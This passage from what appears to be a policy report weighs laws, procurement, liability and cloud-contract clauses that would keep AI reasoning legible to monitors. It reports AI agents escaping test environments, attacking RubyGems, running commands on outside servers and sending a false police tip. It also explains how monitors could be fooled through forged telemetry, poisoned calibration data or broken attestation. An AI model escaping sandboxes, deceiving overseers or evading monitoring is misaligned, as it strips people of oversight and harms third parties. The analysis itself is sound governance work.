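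Other researchers propose combining several imperfect checks instead of relying on one very intrusive one. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent approaches in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and interviews and protection for whistleblowers. A state would have to defeat all of them to cheat safely, so no single inspector would need to see everything. But much of this technology does not yet exist or has not been tested against a determined attacker. A state would also have to trust that the monitoring devices did not send its secrets elsewhere, which is a smaller version of Coe and Vaynman's problem.

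Until such tools exist, states could follow the test-ban treaty and limit only what they can already check. They could begin with published models, whose depth anyone can count. Chinese open-weight developers would give up almost no secrets under that rule, while American companies that keep their designs private would have to reveal at least a verified depth figure. The United States might therefore be more reluctant to agree. Both countries could still train opaque models for their own laboratories and armed forces, which the rule would not cover.

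## Laws, technical standards, procurement and liability

A government doesn't need a treaty to regulate the companies that sell in its market. Legislation also avoids the antitrust problem, because rivals that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with one another. The European Union, California and New York have all passed laws on frontier AI. None of these laws forbids latent reasoning, but they differ in how much a developer would have to disclose about it and whether officials could then intervene.

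### What the existing laws require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with building weapons or a loss of human control. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer can comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will assume that signatories who follow it are complying with the act.

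A signatory of the code sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body, by the time it puts a model on the market. The report includes a high-level description of the model's architecture and how it differs from the developer's other models. It also covers anything that materially changes the risks. The code's examples include a novel architecture that makes models materially more efficient or capable, and a chain of thought that is less legible to people. Constantin points out that signatories therefore now file with the AI Office the reports on monitorability that Korbak and colleagues requested in 2025. Signatories must also keep a detailed description of the architecture for at least ten years, and the Office can ask for it.

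These duties would almost certainly cover full latent reasoning. They might not cover a few extra loops, because a developer could argue that looping isn't novel or that its gains aren't material. The developer would find it harder to justify leaving out a fall in monitorability like Astra's, because the code also covers information about whether safeguards still work.

The AI Office may not receive any of this until the day of release. A developer acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late, but must still provide its reasons for releasing the model and the information about material changes on time. The Office would therefore learn about an opaque design by the release date, but long after the developer had paid for the training run. The public gets at most a summary, from which the developer may remove sensitive commercial information.

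Signatories also promise to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, using criteria they write themselves. If those criteria rely on chain-of-thought monitoring and a latent design makes that monitoring impossible, the developer must find another safeguard or hold the model back. A developer whose criteria never mentioned monitoring could release the model without doing either. Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that since August 2, 2026, the office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Under the act, those measures can include withdrawing a model from the market. But officials would have to identify a risk or a breach of the act, and an opaque design alone might not qualify as either.

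California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a shorter report with each new model. Neither document has to describe the model's architecture or chain of thought, but the framework must address the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight. The company must also regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of risks from internal use.

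SB 53 also requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes. Writing a depth limit into that framework would make a voluntary promise legally binding, and the state's attorney general could sue if the company secretly broke it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws on both the EU code and SB 53, so a developer could probably use one such promise for both. But the company could openly drop the limit by publishing a revised framework and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which the developer in the earlier example would earn back in about 11 hours if it gained $200 million a quarter by switching.

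New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, closely follows California's law. The version legislators first passed in 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That clause might have given the state grounds to block an opaque model, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed it.

| Law | What it would reveal about a move to latent reasoning | Could officials stop the model? | Largest fine |
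|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Architecture, and any material loss of legibility | Yes, if they find a serious risk or a breach | 3% of annual sales |
| California SB 53 | Only what the developer's risk assessments mention | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | No | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

### Early experience with the European rules

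The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some concerned outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. A company that answers incorrectly or misleadingly risks a fine.

In November, the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped their test environments. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Developers can report only what they know, and they would know less if agents stopped reasoning in text. Under the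 code, an incident report must eventually include a root-cause analysis that describes the outputs leading to the incident, but an opaque agent might leave little to describe beyond its actions.

The reporting duty also depends on the company agreeing that an incident counts. Developers must report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but the act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report about its agents' attack on the software service RubyGems. A gradual loss of readability may never produce a serious incident.

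*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the act covers these incidents. The act contains exemptions for research, and the agents escaped during tests. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission may open formal investigations in December or January and could treat the escapes as failures of risk assessment during internal research. A broad research exemption would let a company use a model with opaque reasoning in its own laboratory for months before any European duty applied.

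If a model's reasoning moved from text into vectors, outside evaluators would need its internal activations, and the code allows for this. The Future of Life Institute (2025) notes that signatories must give qualified outside evaluators adequate access, which can include activations as well as the chain of thought. After release, signatories must also let evaluators read the chains of thought "if available", so a signatory whose model writes none would comply with that clause without providing anything.

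### Letters and bills since September 2026

American legislators responded to Astra within a week, mostly with questions. Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Sam Altman on September 9 to ask how OpenAI had assessed the effect of "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth" on oversight and record-keeping. He also asked why the company had released a model that it knew was better at evading accountability, weeks after its agents broke into other firms. These may be the most technically specific questions about AI architecture that a senator has asked a company, but OpenAI is not legally required to answer a senator's letter.

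Senator Chris Van Hollen went further the next day. He asked OpenAI to explain the risk standard it had used to approve Astra and to give technical information to three federal agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to TMTPost's *美国参议员致信OpenAI*, he wrote that OpenAI should immediately stop offering its models to the public if it could not show that they were sufficiently monitorable. This is a rough outcome rule that places the burden of proof on the developer. A statute would have to settle what "sufficiently" means and who would judge, which his demand leaves open.

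Other proposals would affect readable reasoning only indirectly. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator has written safety rules (Scripps News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*). In October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to keep its pause on a new model until independent oversight exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Neither the bill, as Sanders described it, nor the request sets a standard for monitorability.

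Blumenthal's own bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, comes closer. The version he and Republican Josh Hawley introduced in 2025 would have made developers submit advanced models to a federal evaluation program before deployment, with a penalty of at least $1 million for each day of violation. The bill would have let evaluators ask for a model's architecture, but it set no limits on that architecture. At the minimum rate, the penalty comes to about $91 million a quarter, less than half of what the developer in the example gains.

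OpenAI's head of global affairs also called for mandatory national rules based on capability, with testing standards and independent assessments, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). Such rules could include a monitorability test, but a company could support them without accepting any limit on depth.

### What a mandate would have to specify

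A statute, like a private commitment, could contain an architecture rule, an outcome rule or both. However, a court may have to apply the statute. If it contains an architecture rule such as a depth limit, the court can compare a number with a threshold. If it contains an outcome rule, a well-funded company could prolong a dispute between experts about the tests until the model is no longer on sale.

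Legislatures seldom revisit their work, so a design limit written into law that made sense in 2026 might be pointless or harmful by 2032. Congress could write the purpose and the counting method into the statute and let an agency set the limit. It would have to delegate that choice expressly, because federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law after the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*. If a statute only required "readable reasoning", judges would decide what the phrase means.

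The American state laws and the EU act both base coverage partly on the amount of computing used in training. This spares small companies, but it works poorly for a readability mandate because a developer could train a small latent model on a large model's answers and stay below the threshold. A mandate could therefore also cover any model that performs about as well as the best public models, as Redwood Research proposed for outside checks.

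The rule should apply when a developer first uses a model, not when it first sells one, so that internal models are covered. The EU act already requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can happen before training ends. If that notice also had to include a depth figure, officials could object while the design was still fairly easy to change.

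Fines would have to be much larger than those in the state laws to deter developers. In an example with invented figures, a developer has annual sales of $40 billion. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of sales, would be $1.2 billion. That cancels six quarters of gains at $200 million a quarter, but only a quarter and a half at $800 million. The power to remove a model from the market would be a stronger deterrent. If 25% of the company's sales are in Europe, losing them costs it $2.5 billion in revenue every quarter for as long as it keeps the opaque design. This is more than even the $1.08 billion saving at a tenfold efficiency gain, although the comparison sets revenue against savings and ignores whatever an opaque model would earn elsewhere.

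### Standards and the pace of releases

A technical standard could define how to count depth or how to run a monitoring test, so that statutes and contracts would not each have to. In Europe, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC writes standards for the AI Act. If the European Commission accepts a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the parts of the Act it covers. A committee of ISO and IEC does similar work internationally. In the United States, NIST publishes voluntary standards, which have legal effect when an agency writes them into a regulation, a buyer writes them into a contract, or a court treats them as evidence of what a careful company would do.

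Technical standards are slow to write. ISO standards typically take about three years. The European Commission requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the committee missed the deadline. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and GPT-6.2 by mid-November. If a committee began work on a standard for Astra's architecture today, OpenAI might release two more generations of models before it finished.

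The European code took about ten months because a smaller group of appointed experts drafted it and formal approval was simpler. It also requires evaluations to be "at least state-of-the-art", so better methods can become required without anyone amending the text, but developers and regulators may disagree about which method is best.

Splitting the work between a formal standard and a public body would help. The standard could define what changes slowly, such as opaque serial depth, the points in a computation that count as readable, and the form of a report. The public body could then revise the thresholds and tests every six months. Davies and Bearman were reluctant to prescribe tests because developers might game them. A standard for counting depth also avoids that problem, because a model's design determines its depth and training can't lower it.

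Committees also have trouble finding independent experts, because most people who understand how frontier models work are employed by the companies that build them, and attending meetings for three years is expensive. An engineer whose company has a looped model could argue in good faith for a counting method that favors that model. Governments could pay independent researchers to attend, which would cost little compared with the sums at stake.

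### Conditions on government purchases

A government can refuse to buy opaque models without regulating anyone else. It might require each model to pass monitoring tests that the purchasing agency keeps secret, and require the seller to keep the raw reasoning so that investigators could examine it after an incident. The US government has already set conditions on AI purchases. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Anthropic's Mythos on the day OpenAI released Astra. Anthropic has since released newer versions of Mythos, so even a ban by a very large buyer did not end that line of models.

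The size of government contracts suggests why. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Suppose a developer earns $200 million from the government every year and keeps half of it as profit. Losing that business would cost it $25 million a quarter, one eighth of the gain from switching in the mildest of the earlier cases. The table shows how much a developer would have to sell to the government for the loss of those sales to outweigh each gain, again assuming that half of sales is profit.

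| Efficiency gain k | Gain from switching per quarter | Annual government sales needed to offset it | Number of $200 million contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $200 million | $1.6 billion | 8 |
| 3 | $800 million | $6.4 billion | 32 |
| 10 | $1.08 billion | $8.6 billion | 43 |

Agencies also buy AI through cloud providers and contractors, so they have more influence than their direct contracts alone give them. A 2018 law bars federal agencies from contracting with companies that use certain Huawei and ZTE equipment, even if the equipment has nothing to do with the contract. A similar rule for AI would make thousands of contractors choose readable models for their own work. That might raise the sum at stake to billions of dollars, but it would also provoke much more opposition than a condition on what agencies buy for themselves.

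Without such a rule, a developer could sell a readable model to the government and an opaque one to everyone else. This would still have some value, because the developer would have to maintain the readable model, other cautious customers could buy it, and researchers could compare the two. But if the opaque model earned most of the money, the readable one would probably fall a generation behind, and agencies would face pressure to waive the requirement. Procurement therefore seems most useful when the gain from switching is small, and when several governments and regulated industries such as banking ask for the same thing.

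### Liability for choosing an opaque design

Courts can act after an accident even if no legislature has passed a rule on AI architecture. *Suspicious Minds* (Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter, 2026) argues that AI that can't be monitored undermines accountability, and that gains in capability must not make AI harder to scrutinize. It begins with the incidents of 2026. In May, OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, and independent researchers discovered the attack only months later. Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department.

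The false tip illustrates the evidence a court would lose if a model were opaque, since it may then have no record of the agent's reasoning. An agent might send such a tip because it mistook a test scenario for a real one, or because it wanted to distract somebody from what it was doing. The act looks the same from outside, but the developer's failure and the way to prevent a repetition would probably differ. The law distinguishes between accident, carelessness and intent, and an agent's written reasoning is often the best available evidence of which one the act resembles. Experiments on unfaithful reasoning show that this evidence can mislead, but a court can weigh it against other evidence.

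In an American negligence case, the claimant would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand gave a famous formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. If the precaution only reduces the risk, P is the reduction. Suppose that readable reasoning would cut the chance of a $10 billion accident in a given quarter from 5% to 2%. The expected benefit is $300 million. A developer that dropped readable reasoning to save $200 million was negligent by this test, but one that saved $800 million was not. Juries rarely calculate like this, yet they do consider what a precaution would have cost. Negligence law would therefore tend to excuse an opaque design just when the developer had most to gain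 from it.

A claimant could instead argue that the product's design was defective. In many American states, the claimant would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The developer's previous model, with its readable reasoning, is an obvious candidate, and the developer's own system card might document how much easier that model was to monitor. The developer would reply that the older design was slower or less capable. The claimant would also have to persuade the court to treat software as a product, which courts have not consistently done.

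Causation may be the hardest part of a liability claim to prove. The claimant has to show that readable reasoning would probably have prevented the harm, which it wouldn't have done if nobody was monitoring it. Business Standard's *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents* reports that legislators writing to OpenAI in August cited a Reuters report that monitoring systems had been disconnected during some earlier tests. If harm occurred under those conditions, the developer's failure to monitor would matter more than its choice of architecture.

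An opaque design can also protect the company that chose it. Courts may punish a company for destroying records it should have kept for a lawsuit, but they do not generally require it to create records. If the claimant has to prove what went wrong inside an unreadable model, the developer may win because of its own design decision. This is the most serious problem with using liability to protect readable reasoning, and the natural answer is to shift the burden of proof. When a developer has chosen an opaque design and cannot explain a model's harmful act, the court could presume fault unless the developer proves otherwise.

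The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, explicitly covers software. A court can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. That presumption seems more likely to apply to an opaque model than to one that leaves a readable record. However, only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company such as Hugging Face would have to rely on other law.

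Liability could also discourage disclosure. A system card that reports a fall in monitorability gives claimants evidence that the developer foresaw the danger, so the developer's lawyers may recommend publishing less. Under the European code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A statute could extend this rule to monitorability reports, letting claimants use the facts in a report but not treat the act of reporting as proof of fault.

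Even a liability rule that favored readable reasoning would have the usual limits of lawsuits. Courts would rule years after a company decided to switch to less readable reasoning, and no company can pay damages that exceed its worth. Compulsory insurance would help with both problems, because an insurer has to price the risk in advance and might charge more for a model it could not investigate. But insurers have little data on such accidents, so their first prices would be guesses.

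### Pre-release access as a gate

The United States already has a procedure that could hold back an opaque model. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Yet on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

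Thirty days is ten times as long as Apollo Research had with Astra, but government testers would still be examining a finished model. To influence the architecture, the government would need a depth figure before training. A developer could supply that figure voluntarily under the same framework.

The larger difficulty is that outsiders don't know what a model must do to pass. In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its policy on limiting access to advanced models. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026) criticizes the standards for judging national security risk as opaque. The senators also argued that the current approach creates uncertainty for the industry, according to *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (Washington Examiner, 2026). In November,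 The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

An unpublished standard might deter a cautious company from building an opaque model, but it does little to help rivals trust each other. If officials can waive a requirement privately, no developer can tell whether its competitor faced the same test. A framework that published its monitorability criteria and named each model that had met them would solve that problem. The current procedure has real force, but it has no known connection to readable reasoning. It also applies only to releases, so a company could keep using an opaque model internally.

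### Objections to legal rules

Many researchers would object that the law might lock in a design too early. Latent models could turn out to be easier to inspect than models that reason in text, perhaps because researchers learn to decode their vectors. A ban would then protect the worse method and discourage work on the better one. A statute can reduce this risk by exempting small research models and expiring after a few years unless legislators renew it. A depth limit could also exempt a developer that proved its latent model was as easy to monitor as a readable one, much as the European code recognizes alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. Developers would have a strong incentive to submit even weak proofs, so the regulator would need the expertise to reject them.

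Regulatory capture is harder to address because it has partly happened. Martino Lena observes that the AI Office enforces rules whose key terms, including "frontier" and what counts as safe, still depend partly on the companies' own criteria. A company could also exploit a depth limit by lobbying for a number just above its own model's depth and just below a rival's. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of the choices behind a safety claim, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Developers could still make their own choices but would have to disclose them. For monitorability, outsiders could then see, for example, that one company accepted an 80% detection rate from a monitor while another required 95%. The taxonomy would not stop a company from choosing the lower figure, so the regulator would also need to set a minimum. Hungary has proposed placing EU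 safety teams inside frontier laboratories, which would let regulators learn directly some of what they now rely on companies to tell them.

Critics also warn that strict rules would drive development elsewhere. President Trump said in August that legislators wanted to regulate the industry "out of business". The threat to leave is weaker when a law applies to sales. The EU act covers any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it trained the model, so a company that moved its laboratory from California to Singapore would still have to comply unless it gave up its European customers. Some companies might leave the European market for a while, and American officials might retaliate on their behalf. Newsit notes that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could worsen tensions with the United States.

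The possibility that companies will relocate is a stronger objection to rules on internal use. A company that never sells its best model has no customers for it to lose in the regulated market, and could in principle train and run it abroad. A country could respond by regulating its own companies' foreign subsidiaries, as the United States does with some sanctions. That would not cover a foreign developer that neither sells in the country nor depends on anything the country supplies.

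## Conditions set by cloud and chip providers

A developer that moves abroad to escape a law still needs chips, and only a few companies can supply enough for frontier training. Those companies could refuse to serve customers whose models do not reason readably. Developers would have reason to take that threat seriously because computing power is scarce. Anthropic told investors that meeting future demand for advanced AI would be "limited principally by the availability of compute", according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

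### The 2024 proposal

The idea comes from Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024). *Governing Through the Cloud* compares cloud providers to banks, which check who their customers are and question suspicious payments. A provider would protect models from theft, record how much computing each customer used, verify that customers' activities matched their reports, and cut off customers that broke the rules. The main rules it considers depend on how much computing a customer uses for training, which the provider can estimate from the customer's bills.

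US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had already called for cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report those training highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend this to domestic customers and add verification and enforcement, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Since then, most of the progress has been technical, with researchers testing how much an outsider can learn about what a chip is doing from its power use.

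### A sample clause

A contract using the 100,000 depth limit from the earlier sample pledge might read:

> 1. Before the customer trains or runs a general-purpose model on our chips, it will give us a certificate from an agreed evaluator that the model's opaque serial depth is below 100,000. It will also tell us which chips the model will use, and when.
> 2. We may compare this declaration with our own records of chip use, power and network traffic. If they do not match, the evaluator may inspect the job.
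> 3. If the evaluator finds a breach, the customer has 30 days to stop using the model. After that we may switch off the chips it runs on, and after 90 days we may end the contract. The customer will still owe its minimum payments.

The certificate comes from an evaluator because the provider may be a competitor and shouldn't see the design. The evaluator could also re-run logged replies to check that the customer is using the certified model.

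Heim and colleagues found that a provider can easily close a customer's account, but cannot switch off one particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. The list of chips would let the provider switch off the chips running that model without interrupting the customer's other products. If the customer had secretly moved the model to other chips, the provider might have to choose between closing the whole account and doing nothing.

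The clause's last sentence could cost the customer more than any fine in current AI law. Anthropic has committed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing capacity. That averages $2.75 billion a quarter, more than twice what the developer in the earlier example gains from a tenfold improvement in efficiency.

A provider would struggle to add such a clause to a contract it has already signed. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) reports that Anthropic can end its minimum-spend deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier doesn't fix a material breach. If a supplier withheld chips without a contractual right to do so, Anthropic might no longer owe the payments. The provider would have to wait for a renewal or an expansion to add the condition, though expansions are currently frequent.

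Elon Musk has announced a similar but much vaguer condition. When SpaceX leased its Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic in May 2026, Musk wrote that SpaceX could reclaim the computing power if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, notes that the press release did not mention this condition and that it is unclear whether the contract does. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumes that Musk alone would decide what counts as harm. A customer can't plan around a condition this vague, whereas with a depth limit it at least knows what to avoid.

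### What a provider can see

A provider knows who its customer is, which chips the customer rents and for how long. It also records power use and the traffic between machines, and some providers track how busy each chip is. It normally cannot see the customer's code, data, training settings or model architecture. Heim and colleagues concluded that providers could probably tell large-scale training from ordinary use, but could not verify details of the code.

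Later experiments support the first conclusion. Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use, to distinguish training from other work with 98.2% accuracy (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026). Whoever controls a chip's software could forge these readings, so Gargiulo and Kulp instead clamped a probe around the chip's power supply (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026). They distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Disguising training as inference was possible but slowed the training by 28% to 69%.

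Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) took an approach closer to the sample clause. He recorded the current a chip drew during permitted work and flagged any readings that differed, so he needed no examples of forbidden work. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, the roughly 220,000 chips in Colossus 1 would produce about 25,000 false alarms an hour, so a provider would have to combine readings from many chips before investigating.

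A dishonest customer could also corrupt the recordings. Kimpson used 28 minutes of permitted work to set the alarm threshold. Adding 90 seconds of training to those 28 minutes made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely, without raising any alarms that would have revealed the problem. A customer could similarly run a forbidden model while the provider was recording the approved one.

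### Whether looping or latent reasoning would show

No study has shown that power, timing or network traffic can distinguish a looped or latent model from an ordinary one. The experiments above sorted work into broad types such as training and inference, and Kimpson tested only one small ordinary transformer on one chip.

The task will probably be difficult. A 60-layer model that loops three times does the same arithmetic as a 180-layer model but stores only a third as many weights, so a provider might look for an unusually large amount of arithmetic per stored weight as a sign of looping. But a looped mixture-of-experts model that used a third of its weights on each of three passes would have the same ratio as an ordinary model that uses all its weights once.

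A latent step might be even harder to detect. It skips converting the final vector into token probabilities, but otherwise involves much the same computation as a written step. In a 60-layer model with a hidden size of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 100,000, that conversion takes less than 2% of the arithmetic. A cloud provider wouldn't learn much from the traffic leaving the data center either, since developers already keep most of their models' written reasoning from customers.

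Training may offer a better chance of detection. An ordinary model can process a whole training text in parallel, but a model that passes vectors forward has to finish each step before starting the next, unless its developer finds a shortcut. This might produce a recognizable pattern of many short passes, but ordinary models could produce a similar pattern during reinforcement learning, when they also generate text one token at a time.

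Attackers have recovered more detail than governance researchers have tried to recover. Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* describes ModelSpy, which reconstructed the layer structure of AI models from a chip's electromagnetic leakage with up to 97.6% accuracy. If this worked on frontier models, a provider could perhaps count the layers each token passes through. The provider wouldn't need to tell loops from extra layers, because both count toward a depth limit. The count would still miss a vector passed from one token to the next, which adds far more depth.

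Measurements this detailed would expose the customer's trade secrets, and possibly its users' too. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models that compress earlier conversation into stored numbers. They could use a shared chip's power consumption to infer the age of the person whose text a model had processed. A contract would have to limit how finely the provider may measure and how long it may keep the data.

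### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation would let a provider check which program a customer is running without reading it. A secure processor computes a hash of the code, weights and settings as they load, then signs the hash with a key the manufacturer built into the hardware. The provider compares this hash with the one on the evaluator's certificate. If the customer raised the number of loops, the hash would no longer match, as long as it covered that setting.

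The signature proves only that the approved program is running, so the evaluator still has to verify that the program complies. Researchers also change their code many times a day, and each change would need a new certificate unless the contract exempted small experiments. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses automatic checks on secure hardware, including checks by a language model that runs locally so that the developer's information cannot leak. Such checks could reduce the evaluator's work, but a developer might learn to write code that the model misreads.

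Nvidia has offered attestation on its data-center chips since the H100 generation. It is usually used to assure customers that their data is safe from the cloud provider. Using it to enforce a rule on the customer is much less mature. In 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not yet verify rules on data-center computations, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Nobody has publicly demonstrated the use of attestation to enforce an architecture rule across a frontier-scale cluster.

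Attestation can also fail if somebody tampers with the machine. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from Intel and AMD server processors. They could then make work on an Nvidia chip appear protected when it was not. The attacker needs physical access to the server, so the danger is greatest when a developer owns the data center and lower when it rents chips from a provider that controls the building.

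Protecting customers' secrets may also remove some of the evidence the provider now has. Fu and colleagues report that Nvidia recommended disabling power and temperature readings where customers use its confidential-computing features, after researchers used such readings to identify the family and settings of transformer models. A provider that wanted both attestation and power monitoring would need its own external probes.

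### Suppliers that are also owners and rivals

The companies that could impose these conditions have mixed reasons to do so. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* gives the size of Anthropic's SpaceX contracts, and AIStockWire's count of signed contracts gives the OpenAI figures.

| Developer | Main suppliers and contract values | Ties between them |
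|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Oracle, about $300 billion; Microsoft, $250 billion; Amazon, about $138 billion | Microsoft owns part of OpenAI and develops its own models |
| Anthropic | SpaceX, up to $120.5 billion; Google, $111.1 billion; Amazon, $110 billion; Microsoft, $31.4 billion; smaller cloud firms | All four develop rival models; Google, Amazon and Microsoft own stakes |
| Google DeepMind | Google, which also rents from SpaceX | Part of Google |
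| xAI | SpaceX | Part of SpaceX |
| Meta | Largely its own data centers, plus outside contracts | Mostly supplies itself |

Google, SpaceX and Meta supply computing power and also train models, so they would have to apply the depth limit to themselves. A provider that held customers to the limit while training its own opaque models would be using the clause against competitors. But if it kept its own models readable, the clause would stop customers from gaining an advantage over it with opaque ones, so its commercial interest could favor readable reasoning.

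Amazon and Google also profit when Anthropic does well. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, their shares lack ordinary voting rights, so they could not vote as shareholders for readable reasoning. But they influence sales as well as chips. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through their cloud marketplaces. They could decline to list opaque models there without having to find out what was running on any chip.

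SpaceX has more freedom to change its terms, because either side can end the original Colossus lease on 90 days' notice after the first six months. But changing them would put its own income at risk, since such rentals now bring in more than half of it, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*.

How easily a refused customer could go elsewhere depends on the market. When chips are scarce, the provider can soon find another customer, while the refused one may wait a long time for replacement chips. For example, Anthropic's deal with the cloud company Nscale, reported in August 2026, provides chips only from the end of 2027 (ITPro's *Reports*). In a glut, the customer could switch more easily, and the provider would be left with idle machines.

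Anthropic has reduced its dependence by using chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. It is also starting to build its own data centers. A more efficient design would reduce that dependence further. In the earlier example, a threefold gain cut a developer's total computing by a third, so the developer could lose a supplier of a third of its chips and still do the same work.

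### One provider, all of them or a government

| Who sets the condition | Where a refused customer could go | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| One provider | A rival provider | Lost business |
| All large providers | Smaller cloud firms or its own data center | Competition law |
| A government, by licensing data centers | Data centers abroad | New legislation and skilled inspectors |
| A government, through chip export licenses | Chips made elsewhere | Little effect on domestic developers |

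One provider acting alone could slow a customer down, but would probably lose it within a year or two. If providers all set the same condition, it would be much harder to escape. It might also suit developers that would accept limits only if their rivals did, which is how thezvi reads Anthropic's position on pacing. But the providers would face the same legal risk as developers that agree on a design limit, and the smaller providers now signing contracts worth tens of billions of dollars would have strong reasons not to join.

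A license could cover every large data center, including those that developers build for themselves. Heim and colleagues wanted their rules to apply to internal computing for this reason. The government could require an evaluator's certificate before a data center ran a near-frontier model, and withdraw the license if the operator ignored a breach. Providers would then not lose business to rivals by refusing uncertified models. But the government would still depend on evaluators, because it could see no more of a model's architecture than the provider can.

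Chip export controls reach data centers abroad. The United States already requires licenses to export advanced AI chips to many destinations, and could grant them only to buyers that accept depth checks. A rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025 is a partial precedent. It would have tied large exports to security and reporting conditions, but in May, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

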